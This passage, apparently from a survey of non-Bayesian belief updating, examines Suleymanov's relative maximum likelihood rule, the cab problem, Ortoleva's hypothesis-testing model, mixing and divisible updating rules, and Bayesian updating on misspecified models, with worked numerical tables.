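Suleymanov argues that RML can account for conservatism, confirmation bias, base-rate neglect and overconfidence with a single mechanism. Two states of the world and two possible signals are enough for the argument.

Suppose an investor thinks the market is good with probability η and that a jobs report matches the market with probability α. Both numbers are at least one half. The benchmark prior covers four combinations:

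| | Good report | Bad report |
|---|---|---|
| Good market | ηα | η(1 − α) |
| Bad market | (1 − η)(1 − α) | (1 − η)α |

Each bias is a different way of departing from Bayes' rule after the two reports:

| | Underreacts to a bad report | Overreacts to a bad report |
|---|---|---|
| Underreacts to a good report | Conservatism | Base-rate neglect |
| Overreacts to a good report | Confirmation bias | Overconfidence |

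The investor initially thought a good market was more likely than a bad one. Confirmation bias therefore favors the good market after either report, and base-rate neglect favors the bad one. "Overconfidence" here means overinference from both reports.

### Doubting the signal or the base rate

Suppose the investor trusts the base rate but not the accuracy. Reports might match a good market with any probability β from β_min to β_max, and a bad market with any probability γ from γ_min to γ_max. Both ranges contain α. A good report is most likely if reports are as accurate as possible in good markets and as inaccurate as possible in bad ones, so RML gives

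probability of a good market after a good report = ηβ_max ÷ [ηβ_max + (1 − η)(1 − γ_min)]

probability of a good market after a bad report = η(1 − β_min) ÷ [η(1 − β_min) + (1 − η)γ_max]

Bayes' rule has α in place of all four limits. Comparing the odds under the two rules eliminates the base rate. The investor overreacts to a good report when α < β_max ÷ (1 + β_max − γ_min), and to a bad report when α < γ_max ÷ (1 + γ_max − β_min). Confirmation bias occurs when

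γ_max ÷ (1 + γ_max − β_min) < α < β_max ÷ (1 + β_max − γ_min)

Conservatism occurs when α is above both of these limits. It also requires β_max ≥ 1 − γ_min and γ_max ≥ 1 − β_min, so that the investor doesn't move in the wrong direction.

Now suppose the investor trusts the accuracy but not the base rate. The share of good markets might be anything from θ_min to θ_max when the report is correct, and from δ_min to δ_max when it is mistaken. Both ranges contain η. The posteriors become

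probability of a good market after a good report = θ_max α ÷ [θ_max α + (1 − δ_min)(1 − α)]

probability of a good market after a bad report = δ_max(1 − α) ÷ [δ_max(1 − α) + (1 − θ_min)α]

The conditions have the same form as before. Overconfidence occurs when

δ_max ÷ (1 + δ_max − θ_min) < η < θ_max ÷ (1 + θ_max − δ_min)

Base-rate neglect occurs when η is above both limits, provided that θ_max ≥ 1 − δ_min and δ_max ≥ 1 − θ_min. The last two conditions keep the investor from going past the answer that ignores the base rate entirely.

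The following examples set both η and α at 70%:

| What the investor doubts | Ranges | Good market after a good report | Good market after a bad report | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 84% | 50% | Bayes' rule |
| Accuracy | β and γ both 60–80% | 82% | 54% | Conservatism |
| Accuracy | β 40–95%, γ 65–75% | 86% | 65% | Confirmation bias |
| Base rate | θ and δ both 60–80% | 82% | 46% | Base-rate neglect |
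| Base rate | θ 40–95%, δ 65–75% | 86% | 35% | Overconfidence |

Confirmation bias can be more extreme than in the table. If β could be as low as 20%, a bad report would raise the investor's belief in a good market from 70% to 71%, because the investor would think that reports in good markets might usually be wrong. Suleymanov points out that a belief can move against a signal only if the person thinks the signal might point the wrong way.

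### The cab problem again

In the cab problem, Blue cabs correspond to the good market, with a base rate of 85%, and the witness is 80% accurate. Doubt about the witness cannot explain why people usually put the probability that the cab was Green at 80%. Even if the witness might identify every Green cab correctly, that probability rises only from 41% to 47%.

Doubt about the base rate has a larger effect. After the witness says Green, the person adopts the plausible prior with the fewest Blue cabs among correct reports and the most among mistaken ones. If 85% of the city's cabs are Blue, the fourth column below shows how many more accidents each Green cab would have to cause than each Blue cab for that prior to be correct.

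| Lowest Blue share of correct reports | Highest Blue share of mistaken reports | Blue share of all accidents | Accidents per Green cab, relative to Blue | Probability that the cab was Green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 85% | 85% | 1 | 41% (Bayes' rule) |
| 61% | 85% | 66% | 3 | 65% |
| 50% | 85% | 57% | 4 | 70% |
| 15% | 85% | 29% | 14 | 80% |
| 0% | 100% | 20% | 23 | 80% |

To reach 80% by doubting only the correct reports, a person must allow the Blue share to fall from 85% to 15%, which reverses the stated base rate. (The conditions on the plausible priors also require at least a little doubt about the mistaken reports, which pushes the share slightly below 15%.) The last row shows a more natural way to reach 80%. Someone who considers any base rate possible always answers with the witness's accuracy, which would explain why so many people say exactly 80%.

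Some doubt is reasonable, since the problem doesn't say which cabs cause accidents. Benjamin describes a version in which Tversky and Kahneman told people that 85% of the city's cab *accidents* involved Blue cabs. People neglected the base rate much less often, as RML would predict if the new wording removed their doubt.

Other variants are harder to explain this way. In one, the witness did not see the cab but heard an intercom, which 80% of Green cabs and 20% of Blue cabs had. The numbers were the same and the base rate was no clearer, yet the neglect largely disappeared. Maya Bar-Hillel explained that people use the information that seems most relevant to the case, and an intercom seems no more specific than the mix of cab colors. In another variant, 99% of the cabs were Blue, and the neglect persisted. To answer 80% there, someone must find it plausible that Blue cabs cause only about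 a fifth of the accidents. In informal interviews, many participants said the color distribution was irrelevant, which is different from being unsure what it was.

Complete neglect of the base rate is unusual, however. In an experiment with abstract problems, *The Surprising Benefits of Base Rate Neglect in Robust Aggregation* (2024) found that only about 5% of predictions ignored it entirely and 12% followed Bayes' rule. On a scale from 0 for ignoring the base rate to 1 for using it fully, the average participant scored 0.45. The same weight in the cab problem would give an answer of 65% (second row of the table), which requires much less doubt than complete neglect does.

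Another classic problem shows partial neglect of base rates. In 1973 Kahneman and Tversky asked for the probability that a man named Jack, whose hobbies included carpentry and mathematical puzzles, was an engineer. His description came from a set of either 30 engineers and 70 lawyers or the reverse, and people gave almost the same answers in both cases. When *Twin-2K-500* (2025) repeated the question, the average answers were 52% with 30 engineers and 68% with 70. A Bayesian who answered 52% with 30 engineers should have answered 86% with 70.

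Kahneman and Tversky also found that people used the base rates correctly when they had no description. RML gives the same result, because someone who has received no news keeps the benchmark prior. But Benjamin reports a bead-drawing experiment by Troutman and Shanteau in which the experimenter drew a "sample" of no beads, and participants' average belief fell from 69.9% to 66.9%. An empty sample rules nothing out, so under RML their beliefs should not have moved.

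### How much can doubt about accuracy explain?

Under doubt about accuracy, the RML odds after a good report equal the Bayesian odds multiplied by

(β_max ÷ α) × [(1 − α) ÷ (1 − γ_min)]

The product is at most 1/α because β_max can't exceed 1 and γ_min can't exceed α. It is at least 1 − α because β_max is at least α and γ_min is at least zero. The same limits apply to the odds of a bad market after a bad report.

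With equal base rates and 80% accuracy, the Bayesian odds are 4 to 1. The RML odds must therefore lie between 0.8 to 1 and 5 to 1, so the posterior lies between 44% and 83%. If the person is sure that signals are right at least half the time, the lower limit rises to 62%. The table compares these limits with the curve that Augenblick and colleagues fitted to their card experiment.

| Stated accuracy | Lowest RML answer | Lowest if signals are right at least half the time | Highest RML answer | Fitted answer in the card experiment |
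|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 34% | 50% | 67% | 52% |
| 55% | 35% | 52% | 69% | 56% |
| 64% | 39% | 56% | 74% | 64% |
| 80% | 44% | 62% | 83% | 76% |
| 95% | 49% | 66% | 95% | 88% |

The amount of overinference allowed shrinks from 16 percentage points when signals are 51% accurate to almost nothing when they are 95% accurate. This agrees with the finding that people overinfer from weak signals and underinfer from strong ones. But the limits are so wide that almost any sensible answer would fall within them.

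Suleymanov's sharper result is that, if γ_min is one half, overreaction to a good report requires the report's accuracy to be below 2β_max ÷ (1 + 2β_max), which is never more than two thirds. The two-thirds limit looks very close to the 64% at which participants in the card experiment switched from overinference to underinference.

The resemblance is less impressive than it looks. With equal base rates, the RML posterior is β_max ÷ (1 + β_max − γ_min), which equals this threshold and does not depend on the stated accuracy α. Someone who thinks the accuracy is between 50% and 89% will answer 64% whether the experimenter states an accuracy of 55% or 85%, and so will overinfer in the first case and underinfer in the second.

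Kahneman and Tversky once found that kind of insensitivity. Their median participant answered 70% to several card problems whether the decks were two-thirds or five-sixths one kind of card. But Benjamin notes that this result is extreme, and the answers in the card experiment clearly rose with the stated accuracy. RML can fit those answers only if the person's range changes with each question, and it includes no rule for how the range changes.

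One simple rule would allow accuracies from halfway between the stated accuracy and 50% to halfway between the stated accuracy and 100%. For a stated accuracy of 80%, the range would be 65% to 90%. The switch from overinference to underinference would come at two thirds, but the rule gives the wrong answers, 60% for a 51% signal and 78% for a 95% signal. It also gives 60% for a completely uninformative signal, for which almost every participant gave the correct answer of 50%.

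A range that extends equally far above and below the stated accuracy always produces underinference. Overinference requires the range to extend further above than below, by a factor of more than α/(1 − α), which is 1.2 when the stated accuracy α is 55% and 4 when it is 80%. A range of 50% to 54% around a stated 51% produces the observed answer of 52%, and one can find a suitable range for every other accuracy, whereas the curve from Augenblick and colleagues covers all of them with two parameters.

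### Four limits for two answers

The answer to a good report depends on β_max and γ_min, and the answer to a bad report depends on β_min and γ_max. No limit affects both answers, so a theorist can fit the two answers separately. Neither answer is enough to determine its two limits. For example, the answer to a good report depends only on the ratio of β_max to 1 − γ_min.

Suleymanov uses doubt about accuracy to explain conservatism and confirmation bias, and doubt about the base rate to explain the other two biases. But with separate ranges, either kind of doubt can produce all four patterns, so we can't tell from a bias what the person is unsure about. For example, let reports be 65–75% accurate in good markets and 50–95% accurate in bad ones, with η and α still at 70%. The investor then believes the market is good with probability 78% after a good report and 46% after a bad one. By Suleymanov's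 definition this is base-rate neglect, although the investor has no doubts about the base rate.

Requiring β and γ to share one range would remove much of this freedom. Doubt about accuracy would then distort the strength of both signals equally, which can produce conservatism or overconfidence but neither of the other patterns. Doubt about the base rate, with one range for θ and δ, would produce base-rate neglect or confirmation bias. This pairing of biases differs from Suleymanov's. In this restricted version, the person acts just like a Bayesian with the wrong accuracy or the wrong base rate, so the set of priors adds nothing to the explanation.

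The representation theorem doesn't solve the problem in practice, because it requires ten posteriors and an ordinary experiment supplies only two of them. An experimenter could isolate β_max by announcing only that the combination of a good market and a bad report did not occur, though few people would find this a natural way to receive news. After this announcement, the odds of a good market would be ηβ_max to 1 − η.

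A more practical test is to vary the base rate while leaving the signals unchanged. If only the accuracy is in doubt and the ranges stay the same, the base rate enters the formula exactly as in Bayes' rule, so the prior weight must be 1. If only the base rate is in doubt, the evidence weight must be 1. In Benjamin's pooled bag experiments, both weights were well below 1.

Doubt about both numbers does not by itself produce the two biases together. If someone doubted both and knew no other probability involving the market and the report, RML would agree with Bayes' rule, as it does for a person facing a completely unknown urn. To combine the two biases, a theorist must let the ranges change from problem to problem or assume that the person is sure of something odd, such as the probability that the market and the report are both good.

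Confirmation bias presents a similar difficulty. The base rate cancels out of the comparison with Bayes' rule, so the direction of the bias depends on the ranges, not on what the person believes. If the investor with the confirmation-bias ranges in the first set of examples came to think a bad market was more likely than a good one, the bias would still favor the good one.

In an experiment by Gary Charness and Chetan Dave, which Benjamin reviews, two states were equally likely at first and participants saw six signals one at a time. They responded more strongly to signals that agreed with their current belief. There is no reason for ranges set before the first signal to favor whichever state that signal suggests, so to explain this pattern, the participants' doubts about later signals would have to depend on the earlier ones.

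### Why doubt a probability that the experimenter has stated?

Most of the evidence for these biases comes from experiments in which participants are told every probability. Suleymanov argues that people may still have trouble using the numbers, because the calculation is too complex or the information is hard to interpret. They settle for a best guess and some rough limits. Since they know they have not used everything they were told, they cannot rule out other priors.

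Some of the evidence fits this explanation. In the card experiment by Augenblick and colleagues, for instance, better reasoners and people with practice made smaller errors. But the researchers' own noisy-impression explanation fits this result equally well and needs no set of priors.

The benchmark prior is also a weak point, because in all these examples it contains exactly the probabilities that the experimenter stated. The examples therefore assume that a person who finds the numbers too hard to use somehow still arrives at the right best guess, then abandons it when the signal comes. If the best guess were wrong, that error alone could produce the bias.

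RML is also no easier to calculate than Bayes' rule, since it requires the same multiplication and division after a search for the limits that make the signal most likely. When the doubt is introduced because the calculation is difficult, it is harder to defend RML by saying, as economists often do of their models, that people only behave as if they followed the formulas.

The explanation also implies that people who neglect base rates know they are unsure. In *Mental Models and Learning*, Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel (2024) gave participants ample feedback on a problem that produces base-rate neglect, and the mistakes persisted. Their results suggest that mistakes last longer when people have a mental model that omits or misrepresents something important, because such a model makes them confident in their first answer and less interested in feedback. People could be confident in an answer while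 doubting the numbers behind it, but if they knew they had left information unused, they should have been more willing to learn from their mistakes.

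## What rules have been proposed that use a single prior or switch between priors?

People can depart from Bayes' rule even if they hold only one prior at a time. In some economists' models, a person uses one prior until a surprise makes them pick another. In other models, the person always keeps the same prior but combines it with news in a way that violates Bayes' rule.

### Picking a new prior after a surprise

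Ortoleva (2010) introduced the *hypothesis-testing model* in *Modeling the Change of Paradigm*, and a journal version appeared in 2012. In the main example, an investor relies on one economic model until a financial crisis occurs that had very low probability under that model. The investor then wonders whether that model had been wrong all along.

The agent has a *prior over priors*, which gives a weight to each of several candidate priors, and a threshold. They proceed as follows:

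1. Before any news, adopt the candidate with the largest weight and ignore the others.
2. When news arrives, look up the probability that the adopted prior gave it. If this is above the threshold, apply Bayes' rule to the adopted prior.
3. If not, multiply each candidate's weight by the probability it gave the news, adopt the candidate with the largest result, and apply Bayes' rule to that one.

Suppose the agent has a threshold of 0.05 and gives a weight of 0.95 to a fair coin and 0.05 to a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. The table compares the agent's forecasts with those of a Bayesian who starts with the same weights and averages over the two coins.

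| Heads in a row | Probability under the fair coin | Updated weight of the biased coin | Agent's forecast of heads | Bayesian forecast of heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 5% | 50% | 52% |
| 4 | 6.3% | 36% | 50% | 64% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 49.9% | 50% | 70% |
| 6 | 1.6% | 64% | 90% | 76% |
| 7 | 0.8% | 76% | 90% | 81% |

Five heads in a row are improbable enough to make the agent reconsider, but the fair coin still has slightly more weight, so they keep it. After six heads they switch. The agent therefore reacts too little to the first five heads and too much to the sixth. Ortoleva meant to model the overreaction, and cited evidence that people overreact to unexpected and dramatic news.

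The agent is dynamically inconsistent. Before the first toss, they treat the coin as fair, so they prefer a ticket that pays $100 if six heads are followed by a tail to one that pays $60 if six heads are followed by another head. After six heads, they value the first ticket at $10 and the second at $54, so they now prefer the second. The Bayesian prefers the $60 ticket throughout.

Ortoleva suggests several reasons for using one model at a time. Estimating models takes effort, and people may dislike being reminded that they don't know which one is right. They may also neglect unlikely models as they neglect other unlikely things, or prefer simple theories. A simple theory can also predict better, since a complicated one may fit chance patterns in the data.

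### A model that permits almost anything

Ortoleva replaces dynamic consistency with *dynamic coherence*. Suppose learning A makes the agent certain of B, learning B makes them certain of C, and learning C makes them certain of A. Dynamic coherence then requires the agent to hold the same beliefs whichever of the three they learn.

This condition restricts the agent's posteriors only if the agent sometimes gives zero probability to a state that the news leaves possible. Otherwise, learning A makes them certain of B only if B contains every state in A. A circle then requires A, B and C to be the same event, so any posteriors fit the model as long as they give zero probability to the states the news excludes and positive probability to all others.

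The person at Ellsberg's urn who gives blue a probability of two thirds after "not green" can be modeled with a threshold of 0.7 and weights of 0.36 on an even split of the three colors, 0.32 on the prior with no green balls and 0.32 on the prior with no blue balls. Under the even split, "not green" has a probability of two thirds, which is below the threshold, so it counts as a surprise. The agent then multiplies each prior's weight by the probability of "not green" under that prior. This yields 0.36 × 2/3 = 0.24 for the even split and 0.32 for the prior with no green balls, so the agent adopts the latter and reaches the RML answer. The same construction works for every RML agent, because RML never gives zero probability to a state that remains possible.

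Few people would be surprised by something they considered twice as likely as not. A low threshold makes the model informative, but the model then explains fewer of the known biases. A witness's report of a Green cab has a probability of 29%, and a chip of either color from two equally likely mirror-image bags has a probability of 50%. An agent with a threshold of 5% would follow Bayes' rule in both cases, but many people do not.

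The model is more useful for events of probability zero, where Bayes' rule would require dividing by zero. If a hypothesis-testing agent has considered only heads and tails and the coin lands on its edge, the agent turns to another candidate prior. *Ordered Surprises and Conditional Probability Systems* (2022) relates this to an older idea in game theory, in which a person has a ranked list of fallback beliefs and uses the first one that gives the news positive probability. This is hypothesis testing with a threshold of zero. Ortoleva (2014), in *Hypothesis Testing and Ambiguity Aversion*, extends the model to people with a set of priors, who reconsider the whole set if any prior in it gave the news too little probability.

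### Mixing the prior with the Bayesian answer

A simpler way to depart from Bayes' rule is to go only part of the way to the Bayesian answer, or to go past it:

posterior = (1 − λ) × prior + λ × Bayesian posterior

Bayes' rule is the case where λ equals 1. Values below 1 give conservatism, and values above 1 give overreaction. λ is a weight in an average of the probabilities themselves, not an exponent as in the power rule.

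If λ is the same for every signal, the expected-posterior property still holds, because the prior and the Bayesian posterior both average to the prior. This limits how much the rule can explain. In the cab problem, the posterior probability of a Green cab must average 15%, and the witness reports Green 29% of the time. Even if a report of Blue reduced that probability to zero, a report of Green could raise it only to 15/29, or 52%, which is well below the usual answer of 80%.

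Larry Epstein, Jawwad Noor and Alvaro Sandroni used this formula in 2010, following earlier work that explained non-Bayesian updating as a failure of self-control. Epstein (2006), in *An Axiomatic Model of Non-Bayesian Updating*, modeled a person who knows that they depart from Bayes' rule. The model draws on Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer's theory of temptation, in which people who expect to be tempted prefer fewer options. For example, someone on a diet might choose a restaurant that doesn't serve dessert. In Epstein's model, the person is tempted to revise their prior after seeing the signal. Epstein, Noor and Sandroni (2008), in *Non-Bayesian updating*, extended the model to many periods and to people who give too much weight either to their prior beliefs or to the data.

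This account predicts that, in the cab problem, someone who foresees wanting to exchange a ticket worth $17 for one worth $12 after the witness speaks would pay up to $5 beforehand to make the exchange impossible. A Bayesian would pay nothing to remove an option. Probability judgments alone cannot show whether people have this foresight, so most experiments on belief updating provide little evidence about it.

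### Doubting the news

Kovach (2021), in *Conservative Updating*, derived the same formula, with λ no greater than 1, from a different motivation. Suppose a person favors coal power but concedes that alternative energy would be better if climate change were occurring. If they hear that scientists agree it is occurring, a dynamically consistent person switches to alternative energy, but a conservative person may stay with coal because they don't fully believe the news. A person who already favored alternative energy has no such reason to switch to coal. Kovach's axiom permits people to break their plan only when the news conflicts with their original preference, and the mixing formula follows from this axiom.

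Someone who doubts the news, with a λ of 0.75, and learns that a fair die has landed on an even number still gives the odd numbers a total probability of 12.5%. This violates consequentialism as well as dynamic consistency. Kovach's version cannot accommodate overreaction, because a λ above 1 would give the odd numbers negative probabilities.

Kovach lets the degree of doubt vary with the news, which produces other biases. In one example, a person gives a hypothesis a probability of 62.5%, and the probability of a favorable signal is also 62.5%. Bayes' rule would raise the probability of the hypothesis to 80% after a favorable signal and lower it to 33% after an unfavorable one.

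| Weight λ | After a favorable signal | After an unfavorable signal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for both (Bayes' rule) | 80% | 33% | 62.5% |
| 0.5 for both | 71% | 48% | 62.5% |
| 0.8 if favorable, 0.4 if unfavorable | 76.5% | 51% | 67% |

The last row shows confirmation bias. After evidence against the hypothesis, the person still thinks it is more likely true than false. Before seeing any evidence, the person can expect to become more confident. If λ is instead larger for good news than for bad, the person reacts more to good news. But a separate λ for each signal can fit any answer between the prior and the Bayesian posterior, much as RML's separate limits can fit the answers to two signals.

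A person might also be unsure how far to trust a source. Kovach shows that someone who starts with a single prior can then end up with a range of beliefs. With complete uncertainty about λ in the example above, the range is 62.5% to 80% after a favorable signal and 33% to 62.5% after an unfavorable one. A maxmin agent would then value a bet on the hypothesis no more after good news than before, and less after bad news.

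### When the grouping of the evidence matters

Mixing makes beliefs depend on how often a person updates. Cripps (2019) illustrates this in *Divisible Updating* with someone waiting for a bus. Suppose the service is equally likely to be good or bad, and the chance that no bus comes in a given minute is 50% if it is good and 80% if it is bad. After ten minutes without a bus, a Bayesian gives good service a probability of about 1%. A person with a λ of 0.5 who updates every minute gives it 10%. If they instead update only once, at the end of the ten minutes, they give it 25%. With a single update, the figure would not fall below 25% however long they waited.

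Evidence that cancels out can also change this person's mind. If two theories are equally likely and signals are 80% accurate, one signal for each theory should leave the odds even. A person who receives them one at a time with a λ of 0.5 moves from 50% to 65% and then to 48%. (What such a person comes to believe after a very long series of signals is a separate question, and Bervoets, Faure and Renou (2024), in *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models*, show that some departures from Bayes' rule can do better than Bayes' rule when the model is wrong.)

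Cripps calls an updating rule *divisible* if it gives the same final belief whether a person processes the evidence in one batch or in pieces. Cripps proved that divisible rules have a simple form, provided that uninformative signals leave beliefs unchanged, the names of the signals don't matter, and suitable evidence could lead the person to any belief. The person distorts the prior, applies Bayes' rule and then reverses the distortion:

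posterior = F⁻¹(Bayes' rule applied to F(prior))

where F is the distortion and F⁻¹ undoes it. In the cab problem, let the distortion square the odds. The odds of a Green cab are 3 to 17 at first, so the distorted odds are 9 to 289. Multiplying by the likelihood ratio of 4 gives 36 to 289, and taking the square root gives 6 to 17, or 26%. The power rule gives the same answer with a prior weight of 1 and an evidence weight of one half. If the distortion takes the square root of the odds and the last step squares them, the person overreacts and answers 74%.

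Divisible rules generally lack the expected-posterior property. With the squared odds, a report of Blue lowers the probability of a Green cab to 8%, so the average posterior is about 13%, below the prior of 15%. Cripps showed that when there are more than two states, Bayes' rule is the only continuous divisible rule that leaves certain beliefs unchanged and always makes the prior some weighted average of the possible posteriors. *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (2023) points out that both divisible updating and the power rule can also violate *Blackwell* monotonicity, the principle that extra free information never makes a person worse off.

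Cripps is motivated by consistency rather than psychology. A person who has thought carefully about how to update might want the order of the evidence not to matter, so that what they happened to believe first has no special status. But a consistent rule need not be sensible. If F swaps the probabilities of two states, the rule is still divisible, but the person becomes more confident in each state when they see evidence against it.

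Kobayashi (2026), in *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, notes that the power rule is divisible only when the prior weight is 1, which rules out base-rate neglect. The paper also considers what a prosecutor could gain from a judge who neglects base rates. If the judge thinks a defendant is guilty with probability 30% and has a prior weight of one half, an empty message raises this to 40%, because the judge applies the weight again. The prosecutor therefore benefits from sending an empty message before presenting the evidence. Troutman and Shanteau's participants behaved a little like this judge, since their average belief moved toward 50% after an empty sample of beads. Together with Shu and Wu's finding that the grouping of signals affects beliefs, this suggests that divisible rules describe careful reasoners better than typical ones.

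### Staying as close as possible to the prior

Under another group of rules, people change their beliefs no more than the news requires. In *Inertial Updating*, Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid (2023) propose that a person adopts the belief closest to their prior among those that give zero probability to what the news rules out. The measure of closeness can differ from person to person. Someone who uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the new belief from the prior follows Bayes' rule, but other measures can lead to different beliefs.

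Suppose three horses have chances of 60%, 35% and 5%, and one of them drops out of the race.

| How the person measures closeness | Favorite's chance if the outsider drops out | Favorite's chance if the second horse drops out | Second horse's chance if the favorite drops out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kullback-Leibler (Bayes' rule) | 63% | 92% | 87.5% |
| Ordinary straight-line distance | 62.5% | 77.5% | 65% |
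| Probabilities raised to the power 0.8 | 61% | 88% | 83% |
| Probabilities raised to the power 1.2 | 66% | 95% | 91% |
| Bonus of 20 points for a state above 50% | 70% | 94% | 87.5% |
| Bonus of 100 points for the outsider | 63% | 36% | 25% |

A person who uses straight-line distance splits the lost probability equally among the remaining horses, so the outsider gains too much, which resembles base-rate neglect. The powers produce under- and overreaction, and the bonuses produce confirmation bias and wishful thinking. In the last four rows, the person acts as if they had distorted the prior and then applied Bayes' rule, but they don't reverse the distortion afterward, as they would under Cripps's rule.

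Of these people, only the Bayesian is dynamically consistent. Dominiak and colleagues proved that inertial updating and hypothesis testing, in their general forms, permit exactly the same behavior. Someone who keeps a prior and someone who abandons it after a surprise can therefore report identical beliefs after every possible event.

Minimum change is more distinctive when news doesn't simply rule out possibilities. In *Pseudo-Bayesian updating*, Zhao studies statements of the form "A is at least as likely as B". For example, a woman believes that a new virus is less contagious than SARS, then sees her neighbor, a respected doctor, taking SARS-era precautions. She concludes that the virus is at least as contagious as SARS. She had never thought about how the doctor might behave, so she has no likelihoods to put into Bayes' rule.

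Zhao's *conservative rule* moves just enough probability to make the statement true. Suppose someone who thinks a die is fair learns that 1 is at least as likely as 3, 4 and 5 combined. These four numbers have a total prior probability of two thirds, so the person gives one third to 1 and one ninth each to 3, 4 and 5, leaving 2 and 6 unchanged. Zhao proved that the rule's posterior minimizes the divergence D(prior‖posterior) among all beliefs consistent with the statement.

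Under Zhao's rule, people can forget earlier information when they learn something new, which Zhao calls *recency bias*. Suppose three states have probabilities of 20%, 30% and 50%. Learning that the second is at least as likely as the third changes them to 20%, 40% and 40%. Learning next that the first is at least as likely as the second gives 30%, 30% and 40%, which contradicts the earlier statement. Repeating the two statements reduces the bias, and in this example the probabilities approach one third each. Zhao's agent follows Bayes' rule when the news only rules out some states, so the model does not explain the biases found with bags and cards.

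### Doubt about the prior and other motives

Ortoleva's (2024) review, *Alternatives to Bayesian Updating*, separates people who question their prior from those who are biased, have limited attention or memory, want to believe something, or try to change their beliefs as little as possible. The hypothesis-testing agent and the RML agent both question their priors, but at different times. The RML agent has doubts from the start and acts on them whenever the news favors some plausible priors over others, even if the news was probable. The hypothesis-testing agent ignores any doubts until something improbable happens. With a threshold of 5%, this agent would not question their prior after learning "not green". A rare event might make the hypothesis-testing agent change priors even if all the plausible priors gave it the same probability, whereas the RML agent would then follow Bayes' rule.

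Kovach's conservative agent doubts the news instead. Noor and Yang make a similar distinction between Ortoleva's agent, who revises the prior, and one who remains Bayesian but distrusts the source. Epstein's agent trusts both the prior and the source but not their own self-control. Zhao's agent and the inertial agent need not have any doubts. They prefer small changes.

Some of these motives would show up in behavior. Only the self-aware agent pays to remove options, and only Kovach's agent gives probability to things the news has ruled out. But we can't tell from an RML agent's posteriors that the agent doubted the prior, since hypothesis testing and inertial updating can reproduce all of them. RML's advantage is that it permits far fewer posteriors. In the modified urn with at least 20 blue balls and 10 green ones, an RML agent who learns "not green" must give blue a probability between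 57.1% and 66.7%. Hypothesis testing with an unrestricted threshold allows any probability strictly between zero and one.

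## When is a departure from Bayes' rule really Bayesian updating on a different model?

Suppose a market is equally likely to be good or bad, and a jobs report matches it 80% of the time. After a good report, someone puts the probability of a good market at 65% instead of 80%. That is the correct Bayesian answer if they believe that reports match the market only 65% of the time. Measured against the true accuracy, the same answer looks like underinference, with an evidence weight of about 0.45.

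If the base rate of good markets is 70%, the figures are:

| | Someone who knows reports are 80% accurate | Someone who believes they are 65% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a good report | 62% | 56% |
| Good market after a good report | 90% | 81% |
| Good market after a bad report | 37% | 56% |

By the second person's own figures, the two posteriors average to 70%, as the expected-posterior property requires. This person will also carry out any plan they made before the report. But good reports actually arrive 62% of the time, so an observer who averaged the person's beliefs over many reports would get 71.5%. The observer might conclude that the person breaks Bayes' rule, even though the person has only misjudged the reports.

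Economists have explained mistakes as Bayesian updating on a misspecified model since the 1970s. The examples in Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto's *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) include a firm that estimates demand while ignoring its competitors' prices, and a teacher who misjudges the effects of praise because they don't know that an unusually good performance is usually followed by a more ordinary one.

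### Almost any beliefs fit some model

In 2016 Eran Shmaya and Leeat Yariv worked out which posteriors could come from applying Bayes' rule to some model, right or wrong. With two states, the prior must lie strictly between the lowest and highest posteriors. Suppose someone in the cab problem initially puts the probability that the cab was Green at 15%, then moves to 80% if the witness reports Green and 10% if the witness reports Blue. These posteriors average to 15% if the person expects only 7% of reports to be Green. The person must then think that the witness recognizes a Green cab just 38% of the time but mistakes a Blue cab for a Green one less than 2% of the time. These beliefs are Bayesian under that model, although the model is odd given that the court found the witness to be 80% accurate.

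Someone who moves to 80% after one report and 20% after the other fails the test, because both posteriors are above the 15% prior. *The Empirical Content of Bayesianism* (Molavi, 2021) showed that a model can explain even these beliefs if it includes a signal that never arrives. Suppose the person expects each report with probability 15% and silence with probability 70%, and silence would prove that the cab was Blue. Weighted by these probabilities, the three posteriors average 0.15 × 80% + 0.15 × 20% + 0.70 × 0% = 15%. The witness always says something, so an observer only sees the person's belief go up. The person with the misspecified model at Ellsberg's urn made a similar mistake by expecting that the experimenter might announce "not blue".

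Bayes' rule permits so much because it sets only one limit on how far a signal can raise a belief. The probability of a state and a signal together can't exceed the prior probability of the state. If someone thinks a signal has probability *q*, that signal can therefore raise the state's probability to at most the prior divided by *q*. When there are finitely many states and the prior gives each of them some chance, a small enough *q* allows any posterior at all. What observed posteriors can rule out depends on how much the observer assumes about the person's model:

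| What the observer assumes | What the posteriors must satisfy, with two states |
|---|---|
| The person knows how often each signal arrives | Their average equals the prior |
| The person expects exactly the signals that can arrive, but may be wrong about how often | The prior lies strictly between the lowest and the highest |
| Nothing | No restriction, if the prior gives both states some chance |

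Molavi (2025), in *Misspecified Bayesianism*, found that when the possible states have no upper or lower limit, Bayesian updating on a different model still can't produce posteriors with heavier tails than the prior. Suppose everyone's forecast of inflation is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points, and news widens it to 3 points. The ratio of the new probability to the old one then grows without limit as inflation gets more extreme, so no model can explain the change as Bayesian updating.

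Finding that some model fits a person's posteriors is therefore very weak evidence that the person follows Bayes' rule. In Molavi's earlier paper, the observer could not reject Bayes' rule even with unrealistic advantages, such as perfect knowledge of the beliefs of a large number of identical people.

### Asking people to forecast their own beliefs

Bohren and Hauser (2024), in *Behavioral Foundations of Model Misspecification*, make the explanation testable by adding a second kind of data. They suppose that the observer knows what the person believes after each signal and also what beliefs the person forecast before seeing it. They prove that a misspecified model can account for both if and only if the forecast beliefs average to the prior and the person expects exactly those posteriors that can arise. The second condition excludes imaginary signals like the silent witness.

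In the jobs-report example, the person who believes in 65% accuracy must forecast a 56% chance of ending up at 81%. If they forecast 62% instead, their expected posterior is 71.5%, which differs from their prior of 70%, so no model fits.

With three or more signals, the forecast also identifies the model. Suppose the market is equally likely to be good or bad, and two investors both move to 80% after a good report, stay at 50% after a neutral one and drop to 20% after a bad one. The first expects a neutral report 80% of the time and the second expects one 10% of the time. Bohren and Hauser's construction recovers each investor's model from

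perceived probability of a signal in a state = posterior of the state × forecast probability of the signal ÷ prior of the state

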